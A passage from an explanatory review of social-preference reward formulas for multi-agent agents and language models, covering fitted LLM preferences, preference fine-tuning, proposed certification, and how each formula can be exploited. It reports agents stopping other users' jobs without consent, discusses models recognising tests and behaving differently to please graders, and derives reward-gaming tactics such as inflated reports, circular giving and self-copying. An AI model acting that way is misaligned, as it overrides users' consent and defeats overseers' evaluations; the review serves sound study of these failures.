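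They found that cooperation based on such incentives tends to be fragile. As long as there are defectors to fine, an agent that contributes to the common good but leaves the fining to others always does better than one that fines, because fining lowers an agent's own payoff. Agents therefore stop fining, defection returns, and cooperation rises and falls in cycles. Dong and colleagues address this by pushing agents that behave alike in the game to reward and fine alike. A warm glow that offset what agents lose by giving would also remove the temptation to free-ride, but agents would then keep giving when nobody needed the gifts.

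Warm glow would also be hard to recognise from an agent's behaviour. An agent that keeps cleaning may care about the others' apples or may get a reward for cleaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this ambiguity in a model where each agent adds a fraction of the others' rewards to its own. They prove that observing agents in a single group generally leaves their rewards uncertain, even if the observer knows how altruistic each one is. Observing them in several groups can remove nearly all the uncertainty if the groups behave differently enough. Crowding-out experiments use the same logic, since changing what others give helps to separate a taste for giving from concern about the result.

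### Do prosocial rewards evolve?

In every case so far, a designer chose the social term. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved it instead. Each agent in a population of 50 had a small neural network that turned the recent rewards of all five players in a game into an intrinsic reward. The agents learned as usual within their lifetimes, and on a slower timescale the networks of successful agents spread with small random changes.

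When each agent had its own network, selection depended on the agent's own score, and agents met at random, prosocial rewards did not evolve. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without social rewards, which earned about zero, and only moderately better in Harvest. A network that makes its owner clean helps the other four players as much as it helps the owner, so it gains no advantage over their networks.

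Wang and colleagues found two changes that raised group earnings. The first was to match cooperative agents with each other, judging cooperativeness in Cleanup by how much an agent had cleaned in the last episode. Groups then earned a great deal, but only if their agents also had evolving reward networks. The second was to keep random matching but give all five players in a game the same reward network, and select networks by the group's total earnings. This worked as well as matching cooperative agents, and as well as the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

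These results agree with the theory behind homo moralis, in which a moral preference survives only if its carriers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Matching cooperators with each other creates that condition directly. Sharing a network creates the most extreme form of it, because every network then plays only with copies of itself. The evolved rewards still depend on a designer, who now decides who meets whom and whose success counts instead of writing the reward.

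The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two final weights shrank to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is simple altruism. In Harvest, both weights grew large, with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to react when others took too much. Hughes and colleagues had found a similar difference using hand-designed rewards, with guilt producing cooperation in Cleanup and envy sustaining it in Harvest.

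## Language models measured and trained with these formulas

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest began with nearly random policies, so any concern they showed for others came from their reward. A language model has already learned from human writing and ratings before it plays an economic game. Researchers either fit a formula to the choices the model already makes or train the model until its choices follow a formula. Lu and colleagues did both with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

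### GPT-4o as an experimental subject

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used to estimate the preferences of 112 people. These were trust games, ultimatum games, and prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each game came in six versions with different payoffs, and GPT-4o played each version in 50 separate sessions. It stated what it would do in each role and how likely it thought other players were to cooperate.

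They then fitted the formula that van Leeuwen and Alger had fitted to people, which combines envy and guilt with the Kantian weight κ of homo moralis. A noise parameter λ measures how loosely choices follow the formula.

| | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ | Noise λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.61 | 0.054 | 1.77 |

Chen and colleagues, three of the same four researchers, report different figures for this experiment: a guilt of 0.67, an envy of 0.18 and a Kantian weight indistinguishable from zero. In both sets of figures, GPT-4o's guilt is more than twice the human figure. Its envy is about the same as people's in one set and less than a quarter of it in the other, so few conclusions should be drawn from the envy estimate.

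### When choices ignore the payoffs

Even the guilt estimate means less than it seems to. Suppose the first player in a prisoner's dilemma has cooperated. The second player can cooperate, which gives both players R, or defect, which gives the defector T and the partner S. Leaving out the Kantian term, cooperating is better if

β > (T − R) / (T − S).

The table applies this to the six versions of the game.

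| R, T and S | Guilt needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o sessions with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 90, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 55, 90, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 65, 90, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 65, 80, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 75, 90, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 75, 80, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

People cooperated more often in games where the formula requires less guilt for cooperation, with one small exception. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated. A guilt of 0.61 predicts this, but so do 0.9 and 1.5, the last of which is above the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set for people. The games don't distinguish between these values, because a player whose guilt is above 0.56 would have no reason to defect in any of them. The standard error of 0.014 seems to exclude the higher values, but this depends on assuming a particular relationship between how much GPT-4o loses by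 a mistake and how often it makes that mistake.

Lu and colleagues accept this. They call their estimates "pseudo-true values", numbers that reproduce the behaviour within an assumed formula, and suggest that GPT-4o may be applying a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Its stated expectations also don't fit a player who weighs outcomes. GPT-4o cooperated with cooperators 98% of the time but estimated a 67% chance that another player would do the same. For people, the two figures were 31% and 28%.

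Not all language models show high guilt. When Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning, cooperation fell to almost zero, though the models still accepted offers in the ultimatum game. This result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that other frontier models resemble GPT-4o.

### Other models and other wordings

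Other studies had also found strong guilt and weak envy. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to ultimatum games and reported guilt above the human level and envy below it. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the guilt of Gemma, a Google model, at about 0.54 and found that it accepted any positive offer as a responder. The paper describes this as the reverse of the human pattern, although Nunnari and Pozzi found envy larger than guilt in fewer than half of the human estimates.

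*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models that anyone can download. In the dictator game, most of them split the money nearly evenly, and their fitted dislike of inequality exceeded typical human levels. The models became more self-interested when the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange. Even switching from the first person to the third changed the allocations systematically.

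A formula that depends only on payoffs cannot explain this, because the payoffs were the same. The fitted weights therefore describe a model's behavior under a particular wording. Cook and colleagues also found that the models referred to the economics literature in their written reasoning, so an even split may partly reflect recall of a famous experiment.

Newer estimates come from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are mid-sized models and not the strongest of late 2026. Apart from a scaling factor, their formula is

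U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − e · |X − Y| + v · E,

where X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental result. The weight a measures altruism and e measures dislike of inequality. They also estimated how often a model plans only one step ahead, repeats its last move or picks at random. Otherwise, short-sighted play could pass for selfishness.

Abels and colleagues fitted the formula twice, once to 15 tests of one-off choices and once to three games of up to five rounds. In the tests, all three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own. In every game, the altruism weight was close to zero. In the final round of the games, the models' choices earned them more than predicted from the test results. But weights fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others.

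The partner in these games was a script, and the prompt included the script's rule. A model may treat a script's earnings as unimportant, so the result doesn't prove that it would be as selfish towards a person.

The inequality weight was near zero in both settings, which seems to contradict the earlier findings of strong guilt. Much of the contradiction comes from the formulas, because guilt β is the same as Charness and Rabin's weight on the other player's payoff when a player is ahead. A model with a guilt of 0.5 and no envy is therefore indistinguishable from an even-handed altruist whenever it is ahead. The gap between tests and games is harder to explain away, so a weight measured in a dictator game is a poor guide to how a model will behave when it shares a resource over several rounds.

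Abels and colleagues also told the models what to prioritize. The models' average altruism weight in the games was 0.05 when they were told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 when told to care only about the partner's. Intermediate instructions were less effective, as profiles meant to put a third or a half of the total weight on money produced almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment produced a weight of 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. Users can apparently turn a concern on or off with instructions, but cannot set its strength precisely.

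### Training on solved games

Lu and colleagues also tried instructions with GPT-4o. Describing it as self-interested or as moral changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond to payoffs, so they trained two versions of the model. One was meant to follow homo economicus, who maximises only their own payoff, and the other homo moralis with κ = ½.

For each version, they drew 400 sets of prisoner's dilemma payoffs and computed the best strategy under the chosen formula, assuming that other players cooperate as often as van Leeuwen and Alger's participants did. Each training example pairs a description of the game with a written calculation and the answer. In one simplified example, two cooperators earn 81 each, two defectors earn 38 each, and a lone defector earns 90 while the partner gets 34. If 28% of second players return cooperation, cooperating first earns an average of 0.28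 · 81 + 0.72 · 34, or about 47. Defecting first earns about 44. A selfish player should therefore cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

This procedure is supervised imitation. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce the written solutions but never rewards it for the payoffs it obtains. Only the program that solves the games maximises the formula. Training therefore does not push the model to search for unusual behaviour that would score higher, but the model may learn to copy the form of a solution without doing the calculation.

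Something like that happened to the self-interested version, which cooperated first and defected second in all six test games, in every session. By its own stated expectations, cooperating first was a mistake each time. In the game where mutual cooperation earns 45 points, it could expect 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many games like the one above, where cooperating first earns more. They had chosen 80% of the examples so that the selfish answer would differ from those of other preference types.

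The moral version responded to payoffs more sensibly. It always returned cooperation in five of the games, but did so only 32% of the time in the game where mutual cooperation pays 45. Homo moralis has a reason to defect there, because if all second players betrayed cooperators, a player equally likely to have either role would earn 50 on average (the average of 90 and 10). The agent did less well in the next game, where mutual cooperation pays 55. It cooperated every time, even though the formula favored defecting. With κ = ½ and the agent's expectation that 90% of first players would cooperate, defecting gains about three times as much on the selfish side of the formula as it loses on the moral side.

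Refitting the formula to the trained versions shows how far each one moved towards its target.

| | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the self-interested version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version after training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Target for the moral version | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral version after training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral version came close to its target for κ but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt weight. The self-interested version's guilt and Kantian weights were closer to those of people than to zero. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act as it does, because the two halves of the formula are then nearly equal.

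Training on the prisoner's dilemma carried over poorly to some choices in the other games. In the most uneven ultimatum offer, the proposer keeps 85 and the responder gets 15, but each gets 10 if the responder rejects it. Accepting scores higher under both formulas. The self-interested version always refused and the moral version accepted only 2% of the time, compared with 54% for the original GPT-4o and 81% for people. These refusals look like envy, but the fitted envy weight is about zero for both versions, so a single set of preference weights doesn't reveal them.

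In the trust game, a self-interested second player should keep everything, but this version shared in 55% of cases. It shared more often when keeping everything paid 90 (77%) than when it paid 80 (33%), although a higher payoff for keeping should make sharing less likely.

### Driving dilemmas

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the training affected decisions outside these games by asking about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill a larger number of pedestrians. All versions of the model said that swerving to save the pedestrians was the moral choice, so this question could not distinguish between the preferences. In the original survey, 74% to 79% of people gave the same answer.

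The two versions differed more clearly in their answers about buying a car. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral version's answers were 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret the first pattern as self-interest and the second as applying a universal rule.

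That reading is generous. A self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, but the self-interested version's willingness to buy one with a family member on board was 0, compared with 46 for people. The moral version's answers were also close to the original GPT-4o's answers of 71 and 66, so training did little except make them slightly more uniform.

### Pricing under two prompts

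In the pricing experiment, two copies of an agent repeatedly set prices for competing products that each cost 1 to make. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales volume. The table gives average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds, with three runs for each entry.

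| Pair of agents | Profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both prompts, and their prices varied least with the wording. Under the profit prompt, however, a moral agent charged 1.68 when it faced a self-interested agent, more than when it faced another moral agent. The self-interested pair averaged 1.73 under that prompt, only a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, although Chen and colleagues describe the pair as settling at the monopoly price.

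The Homo moralis formula implies prices above the competitive level, although Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. A Homo moralis seller takes into account what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With this experiment's demand function and κ = ½, two such sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Low prices benefit customers, but the formula does not include customers' interests.

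So the training lowered prices for some reason other than the formula. The model may have learned a broader association between the training text and fair dealing. This could also help explain why Chen and colleagues found that the model's score for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.84 after the Kantian training, although the training examples were all prisoner's dilemmas. Both effects are desirable, but a designer relying on the formula would have predicted prices wrongly.

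### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small version of Google's Gemma 2, which generated its own moves in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

One of their moral rewards is a rule against betrayal:

r = −ξ if the agent defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and r = 0 otherwise.

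Another reward is utilitarian and adds the two players' payoffs together. The agent gets 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting when its partner cooperates, and 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting when its partner defects. Cooperating is therefore always better for the agent, so a selfish partner can exploit it, as one can exploit Peysakhovich and Lerer's strong altruists.

The penalty allows more strategies. An agent can avoid it by always cooperating or by copying its partner's last move. After the partner defects, neither action is penalized, so the penalty alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Tennant and colleagues also trained agents on the penalty combined with the agent's own payoff. Defecting in this game always earns 1 more than cooperating, so with this combined reward and ξ greater than 1, the agent does best in each round by cooperating after its partner cooperates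 and defecting after its partner defects, which is tit-for-tat.

This resembles conditional cooperation in people, but the agent either betrays a cooperator or doesn't, so there is none of the partial matching that makes human contributions decay. The penalty also applies only when the agent is less cooperative than its partner, whereas the imitators in Eccles and colleagues' work lost reward for being more cooperative as well. It requires information only about the partner's last move, not about beliefs or intentions. This makes it much easier to program than Rabin's formula, but it also means that an accidental defection counts the same as a deliberate one.

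Tennant and colleagues found that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other two-player games, and that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier. The other games also used small payoff tables, so they were fairly close to the training task. These results don't show whether a rule against betrayal would shape a model's conduct in ordinary work, where someone first has to decide what counts as defecting.

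### When every user has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied how AI agents behave in settings closer to ordinary work. It compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers shared the machines that test new code, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. The paper did not fit any preference formula or train a model with one.

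The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row covers cases where the relevant facts arrived over several calls. It shows how often the clinic both gave the urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to make way.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
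|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code testing | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The agents' preference for their own users seems to explain only part of the problem in these apparent social dilemmas. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never acts leaves its own user's jobs undone, so it gains nothing by holding back.

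In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. At least 94% of these requests had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but only 47% to 67% had reached the text that agent was working from when it ordered. Caring more about the other user would not have helped an agent that had not yet received the request.

In the computing setting, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it, so a reward based on the group's total would tend to encourage it. Inequality aversion might discourage an agent from taking over the budget, but it would also discourage giving most of it to whoever has the most valuable job.

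The remedies that worked were mostly procedural. With four or eight users, teams did better than the single agent when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. When agents had to read their messages before placing an order, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without that requirement. They still recommend research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Their results suggest that such training would need to be combined with working communication channels and clear responsibilities.

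### Certifying a model by its preferences

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use fitted preferences to assess a model before it goes into service. An accredited evaluator would get access to the model, have it play many variations of economic games, and estimate the weight it puts on envy, guilt and universal rules. The evaluator would then check whether those estimates predict the model's behaviour in related simulations, such as a pricing market. The developer would not have to publish the model's code or training data.

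A certificate would cover one version of the model with a specified prompt, set of tools and purpose, and any change would require new tests. Developers whose models passed, and who disclosed information about their reward models, would be presumed not to have been negligent if the certified model later caused harm, though a claimant could rebut this. A stricter scheme would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certification. Standards could vary by use. A pricing agent might have to keep its prices near competitive levels, while an agent that manages someone's money might have to pass versions of the trust game.

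Chen and colleagues raise the objection that a firm could add a layer that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly. They reply that evaluators can draw from an enormous range of payoffs, wordings and settings, and that playing equally fairly whatever the payoffs is itself a warning sign. They would treat deliberate evasion the way emissions law treats devices that cheat on exhaust tests.

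Cook and colleagues' findings strengthen the objection, since models already mention the relevant literature in their reasoning and behave more selfishly when the task is disguised. This doesn't require a firm to add a special layer, since a model that has learned to please its grader could behave the same way. Disguised games are a good but limited remedy. The second part of the reply is weaker because the formulas and the human estimates are public, so a model that recognises a test could make its answers respond to payoffs just as people's do.

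A certificate could also mislead when nobody is cheating. The models Abels and colleagues tested looked altruistic in one-off choices and selfish in games. An evaluator who knew only that the moral version of GPT-4o had a high Kantian weight would have predicted prices above the competitive level under either prompt, but its prices were below that level under the competitive prompt. Chen and colleagues rightly insist on checking predictions in new settings, and the existing results suggest that this check should count for more than the fitted numbers.

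No deployed language model is publicly known to have been trained on an explicit social preference formula. Developers describe training models with human or AI ratings, written principles and rewards for following particular rules. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses such a formula, because outsiders can usually observe only part of what a developer trains a model to do, as Chen and colleagues note.

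## What each formula favours under strong optimisation

Before training anything, a designer can work out which behaviour a formula scores highest. Trained agents may never find that behaviour, but stronger optimisation brings them closer to it, so it shows what the designer is asking for. The table covers agents with a strong social term. "Derived" marks results that follow from the formula alone.

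| Formula | Highest-scoring behaviour | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Lowering one's own payoff when ahead | Some stopped eating |
| Envy | Lowering the payoff of whoever is ahead | Seen in several games |
| Warm glow | Giving without end, including gifts that cancel out | Derived |
| Reciprocity | Feuds as well as friendship, and looking kind | Derived |
| Altruism | Raising the total, whoever gets it | Seen, except for inflated reports |
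| Homo moralis | A universal rule that favours one's own role | Derived |

### Guilt and the smoothing multiplier

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is ahead of everyone gains 1 − β in utility from one more unit. Nunnari and Pozzi explain that Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1 because a player with a β above 1 would burn money to reduce their lead. Suppose β is 1.2 and the payoffs are 10 and 4. The player who is ahead has a utility of 10 − 1.2 × 6 = 2.8. Burning one unit raises it to 3, and burning six raises it to 4.

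Where giving is possible, it raises utility more than burning does, because a gift both lowers the giver's payoff and raises the recipient's, which narrows the gap between them faster. With two players, giving away a unit raises the giver's utility once β is above 0.5. In a group of five, giving a unit to one other member reduces the giver's average lead by only 1.25, so β must be above 0.8. In a group of a hundred, the threshold is 0.99, almost the same as for burning. As the group grows, the difference in the guilt term between giving a unit to one person and destroying it shrinks.

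The guilt weight that worked best for Hughes and colleagues was 0.05, which looks safely below 1. But their agents compare fading tallies, so one apple is penalised many times. An agent that is ahead of all the others and eats an apple pays β at once. One step later, the apple still counts for γλ in the tally, and the agent discounts that step's penalty by γ. If the agent stays ahead, the total is

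β · (1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …) = β / (1 − γ²λ).

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, for example, the multiplier is about 22.5, so a β of 0.05 has an effective weight of about 1.13. The agent then loses about 0.13 overall by eating an apple, so it does better to leave it. The effective weight passes 1 only if the lead lasts about 50 steps, and it is halved for an agent that is ahead of only half the others.

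Mohamed and colleagues saw something close to this in Cleanup, where a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating apples. Those agents passed up rewards they could have had, but no experiment has shown agents with this penalty destroying rewards they already held.

Hughes and colleagues' short-run argument for why guilt works also needs a weight above 1, and the same arithmetic shows a problem with it. In the short run, a cooperator only gives up some reward, so the penalty treats useful sacrifice and pure waste the same because it does not measure whether anyone benefits later.

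### Envy and retaliation

Suppose five agents have no guilt, and one of them is behind the other four. As in Harvest, it can pay 1 to fine another agent 50. If the target's lead is L, removing it is worth αL/4. The fine costs the punisher 1 directly and leaves it one unit further behind the three agents it did not fine, which costs another 3α/4. In a single round, fining therefore pays if

L > 3 + 4/α.

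The target has to lead by more than 3.8 units at α = 5, the value Hughes and colleagues used, and by more than 11.6 units at the human mean of 0.467. The group loses 51 units in both cases, because the formula gives no weight to how far the target falls once it is no longer ahead.

Smoothing brings the two thresholds close together. With the same γ and λ as before, and if the leads persist, the human weight has the same effect as a weight of 10.5 without smoothing, and its threshold falls from 11.6 to about 3.4. A designer who uses the human value of α with smoothing therefore gets an agent almost as quick to fine as one with α = 5.

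One fine can also set off others. Suppose the payoffs are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, every agent has α = 5, and each agent takes whichever action gives it the highest utility at that moment. The agent with 0 gains only 0.25 in utility by fining one of the others. Its victim drops to −46, which is 50 behind each of the three bystanders but only 45 behind the agent that fined it. The victim therefore does best by fining a bystander, which raises its utility by 56.5. That bystander then fines the next, and so on until the last victim fines the agent that started it. After five fines every agent has lost 51 units, and the first agent is again 4 behind the others. Because the incentive to fine depends on the differences between payoffs, the first agent has the same incentive as before.

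Agents that foresee retaliation would withhold some of these fines. But trained agents have still ended up in costly exchanges of fines in Harvest. The derivation suggests this happens because envious agents choose whom to fine by wealth, regardless of who did what.

### Levelling down

Philosophers debating equality face a version of this problem. In *Equality or priority* (1991), Parfit considers the view that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in one respect than a world where some people are better off. Most people find that hard to accept. Defenders of equality can reply that equality is one value among several, and that the loss of welfare usually outweighs the gain in equality.

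That reply does not work for an envious reward function. When another player is ahead, the formula gives that player's welfare no positive weight that could outweigh the gap. For example, a player who gets 5 while the other gets 10 has a utility of 5 − 5α. If both get 4, that player's utility is 4, which is higher whenever α is above 0.2. At the human mean for α, the formula therefore counts the change to 4 each as an improvement overall, not just in one respect, even though it makes both people worse off.

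The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues were levelling down when they pressed a button to destroy a richer agent's apples.

### Giving in circles

Under a warm-glow formula, an agent receives a reward of v for each unit it gives away, whether or not the gift helps. Two agents can therefore keep earning reward by passing a single unit back and forth. Their rewards grow without limit as the game gets longer, though neither ends up with more units than it started with.

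Discounting keeps the total reward finite but hardly discourages agents from passing a unit back and forth. An agent that gives up a unit and gets it back one step later loses 1 − γ, or 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. If each agent expects the other to return the unit, the loop is worthwhile whenever v, the bonus per unit given, is above 0.01. If v is above 1, an agent gives even without that expectation. A bonus for each act of giving, regardless of size, is even easier to exploit, because the agent can split one gift into a thousand.

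No trained agent has shown this loop under a warm-glow reward, though Dong and colleagues designed their training to prevent a similar one.

An agent may also create the problem it is rewarded for solving. Suppose the designer of Cleanup rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove. At most one new piece appears every two steps on average, so five cleaners soon compete for a small supply. Agents in Cleanup can't put waste into the river, but if they could, this reward would favour dumping waste and removing it again, regardless of the effect on the apples.

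### Retaliation after an error

Tennant and colleagues combined an agent's own payoff with a rule against betrayal, which makes tit-for-tat the best choice in each single round. Tit-for-tat works well if nobody makes mistakes. But *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes how, after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection.

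In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns an average of 2.5 while the moves alternate. A further error turns the alternation into mutual cooperation half the time and mutual defection the other half. Any error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, so each averages

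½ · 2.5 + ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 1 = 2.25.

Rare errors only make the process slower. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that two players who choose at random do equally well. In a short game with very rare errors, the average would stay near 3.

This problem comes from maximising each round separately, so a more far-sighted optimiser would partly reduce it. When a player knows its partner copies its last move, forgiving one defection replaces payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 with a steady 3, which is better whenever the discount factor is above ⅔.

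Fixed rules can also be more forgiving, at a price:

| Strategy | How it handles an error | What a partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Retaliates only after two defections in a row | Defect every other round and average 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Forgives each defection with some probability | Gain from single defections if that probability is above ⅓ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a move that paid well and changes one that did not | Always defect and average 3, leaving the player 0.5 |

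### Feuds and the appearance of kindness

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocity formula can reward players for being unkind to each other, because it multiplies a player's kindness by the partner's kindness, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose both players defect in the same prisoner's dilemma, and both expect it. Each leaves the other with 1, when cooperating would have given 5. The midpoint is 3, so each player's kindness is −2. The product is 4, and each player's utility is 1 + 4Y, where Y is the strength of reciprocity.

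If both players cooperate and expect cooperation, each gives the other 3 instead of 0, which is a kindness of 1.5, so each player's utility is 3 + 2.25Y. Once Y is above about 1.14, mutual defection scores higher than mutual cooperation. A strongly reciprocal agent that can influence the outcome therefore has a reason to bring about mutual defection. Rabin's formula avoids this because its added 1 keeps the kindness term from rising above zero when the partner is unkind.

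An agent also gains by influencing what its partner believes. In the version of the game where one player moves first, a second mover with Y = ½ who knows that the first mover has correct expectations returns cooperation two thirds of the time. If the first mover convincingly pretends to expect defection, its cooperation looks kinder, so the second mover always returns it and the first mover's average payoff rises from 2 to 3.

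People rejected the same 8-2 split far less often when the proposer had turned down a greedier option. An agent that controls which alternatives its partner sees could therefore make an unequal offer more likely to be accepted by showing a greedier one and declining it.

A reward for matching others' contributions gives a perfect score even to a group in which nobody contributes, the same flaw noted earlier for the imitators in Cleanup.

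### Altruism and the truth of reports

An altruist adds up payoffs and ignores how the group divides them. In Cleanup, the altruistic groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained on true rewards produced 1,530 apples per episode. The richest agent ate a third of them and did almost no cleaning. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The formula scores a unit of payoff the same whoever receives it, so this unequal split was not a training failure.

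Even a small altruism weight can be enough to produce very unequal earnings. In a group of three, tuning selected a weight of 0.01, and the agents earned 585, 425 and 0. Altruism in these experiments used the same fading tally as guilt, so smoothing multiplies its weight in the same way. Larger weights can also stop useful work, as in Harvest, where they made agents stop harvesting when altruism was based on what others could expect to earn.

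An altruist that a selfish partner can exploit in the prisoner's dilemma can also be exploited through false reports. With a weight of w = 0.5 on the other agent's reward, it will not give up one unit to give that agent one. If the other agent reports three times its real reward, the effective weight is 1.5, and the altruist gives everything away. Guilt creates the opposite incentive, since agents that want help from a guilty partner do best to understate what they have. Mohamed and colleagues observe that vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another at all.

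The closest experiment, by Mohamed and colleagues, gives little sign that such reports would have worked on its agents. Apples were worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. Even agents that saw the true rewards did not leave more apples to those that valued them more. But the agents used weights selected for a game in which everyone valued apples equally, and none could choose what to report.

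Homo moralis does not use reports of others' rewards, but an agent can still exploit it if policies can depend on an agent's identity. Agent 1 can then adopt the rule "agent 1 eats and everyone else cleans". When all five copies follow this rule, agent 1 gets every apple, so the rule passes the universal test when judged by agent 1's payoff. The designer can prevent this by averaging the payoff over all five roles. The formula then favours whichever rule gives the largest total payoff, however unequally it divides the apples.

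### Units, peers and sharp thresholds

The formulas need payoffs in comparable units, and they give different results when payoffs grow. If the weights in Ockenfels and Bolton's share formula are set so that a dictator with 10 units keeps 7, a dictator with 25 units or more keeps everything, because the penalty for an unfair share is capped while the value of money keeps growing. An agent that looks fair when dividing small sums can therefore become selfish once it finds a way to earn more.

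The designer also has to decide who counts as a peer. An agent that is 10 units ahead of a single other agent has a guilt penalty of 10β. If nine more agents with the same payoff as its own join the comparison, its average lead falls to 1 and its penalty falls to β. An agent that can launch copies of itself could reduce its penalty this way without helping the poorer agent.

An agent can also exploit limited information. In the local version of inequity aversion in *Fairness over Equality*, an agent relies on the agents it can see for their most recent estimates of those it can't. If it avoids news of a struggling neighbour, it can keep using an old estimate that gives it a smaller inequity penalty. This resembles the behaviour of the people who chose not to learn how their choice affected someone else, although an agent trained on the formula could do it without having a self-image to protect.

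Linear formulas then turn small errors in any of these quantities into large changes in behaviour. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, raising λ from 0.96 to 0.975 raises the effective guilt weight from 0.85 to 1.13. The agent eats at the lower value, but at the higher value it does not eat if it expects to stay ahead. Few designers would expect such a small change in how quickly a tally fades to have this effect.

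### Why people seldom go this far

Most laboratory tasks offer a handful of options and end within an hour. A dictator in the dictator game can't pass the same ten dollars back and forth a thousand times. The warm glow of a real gift presumably depends on believing that the gift does some good, and the glow fades with repetition. The warm-glow formula leaves out both facts because experimenters did not need them to explain a single donation.

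People also choose imprecisely. Under the model of noisy choice introduced at the start, someone who would lose 0.13 in utility by taking an apple still takes it 47% of the time at θ = 1. At θ = 50, the odds against taking it are more than 500 to 1. The preference is the same in both cases, but only the more precise chooser's behaviour clearly shows what it favours.

Nobody acts on one formula alone. Someone who envies a neighbour also has to consider the law, their own idea of decency and the neighbour's friends. These restraints are imperfect, since people do destroy each other's money in experiments built to allow it. But they limit the damage from any one motive, and an agent whose reward contains only that motive lacks them.

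### Remedies and what they cost

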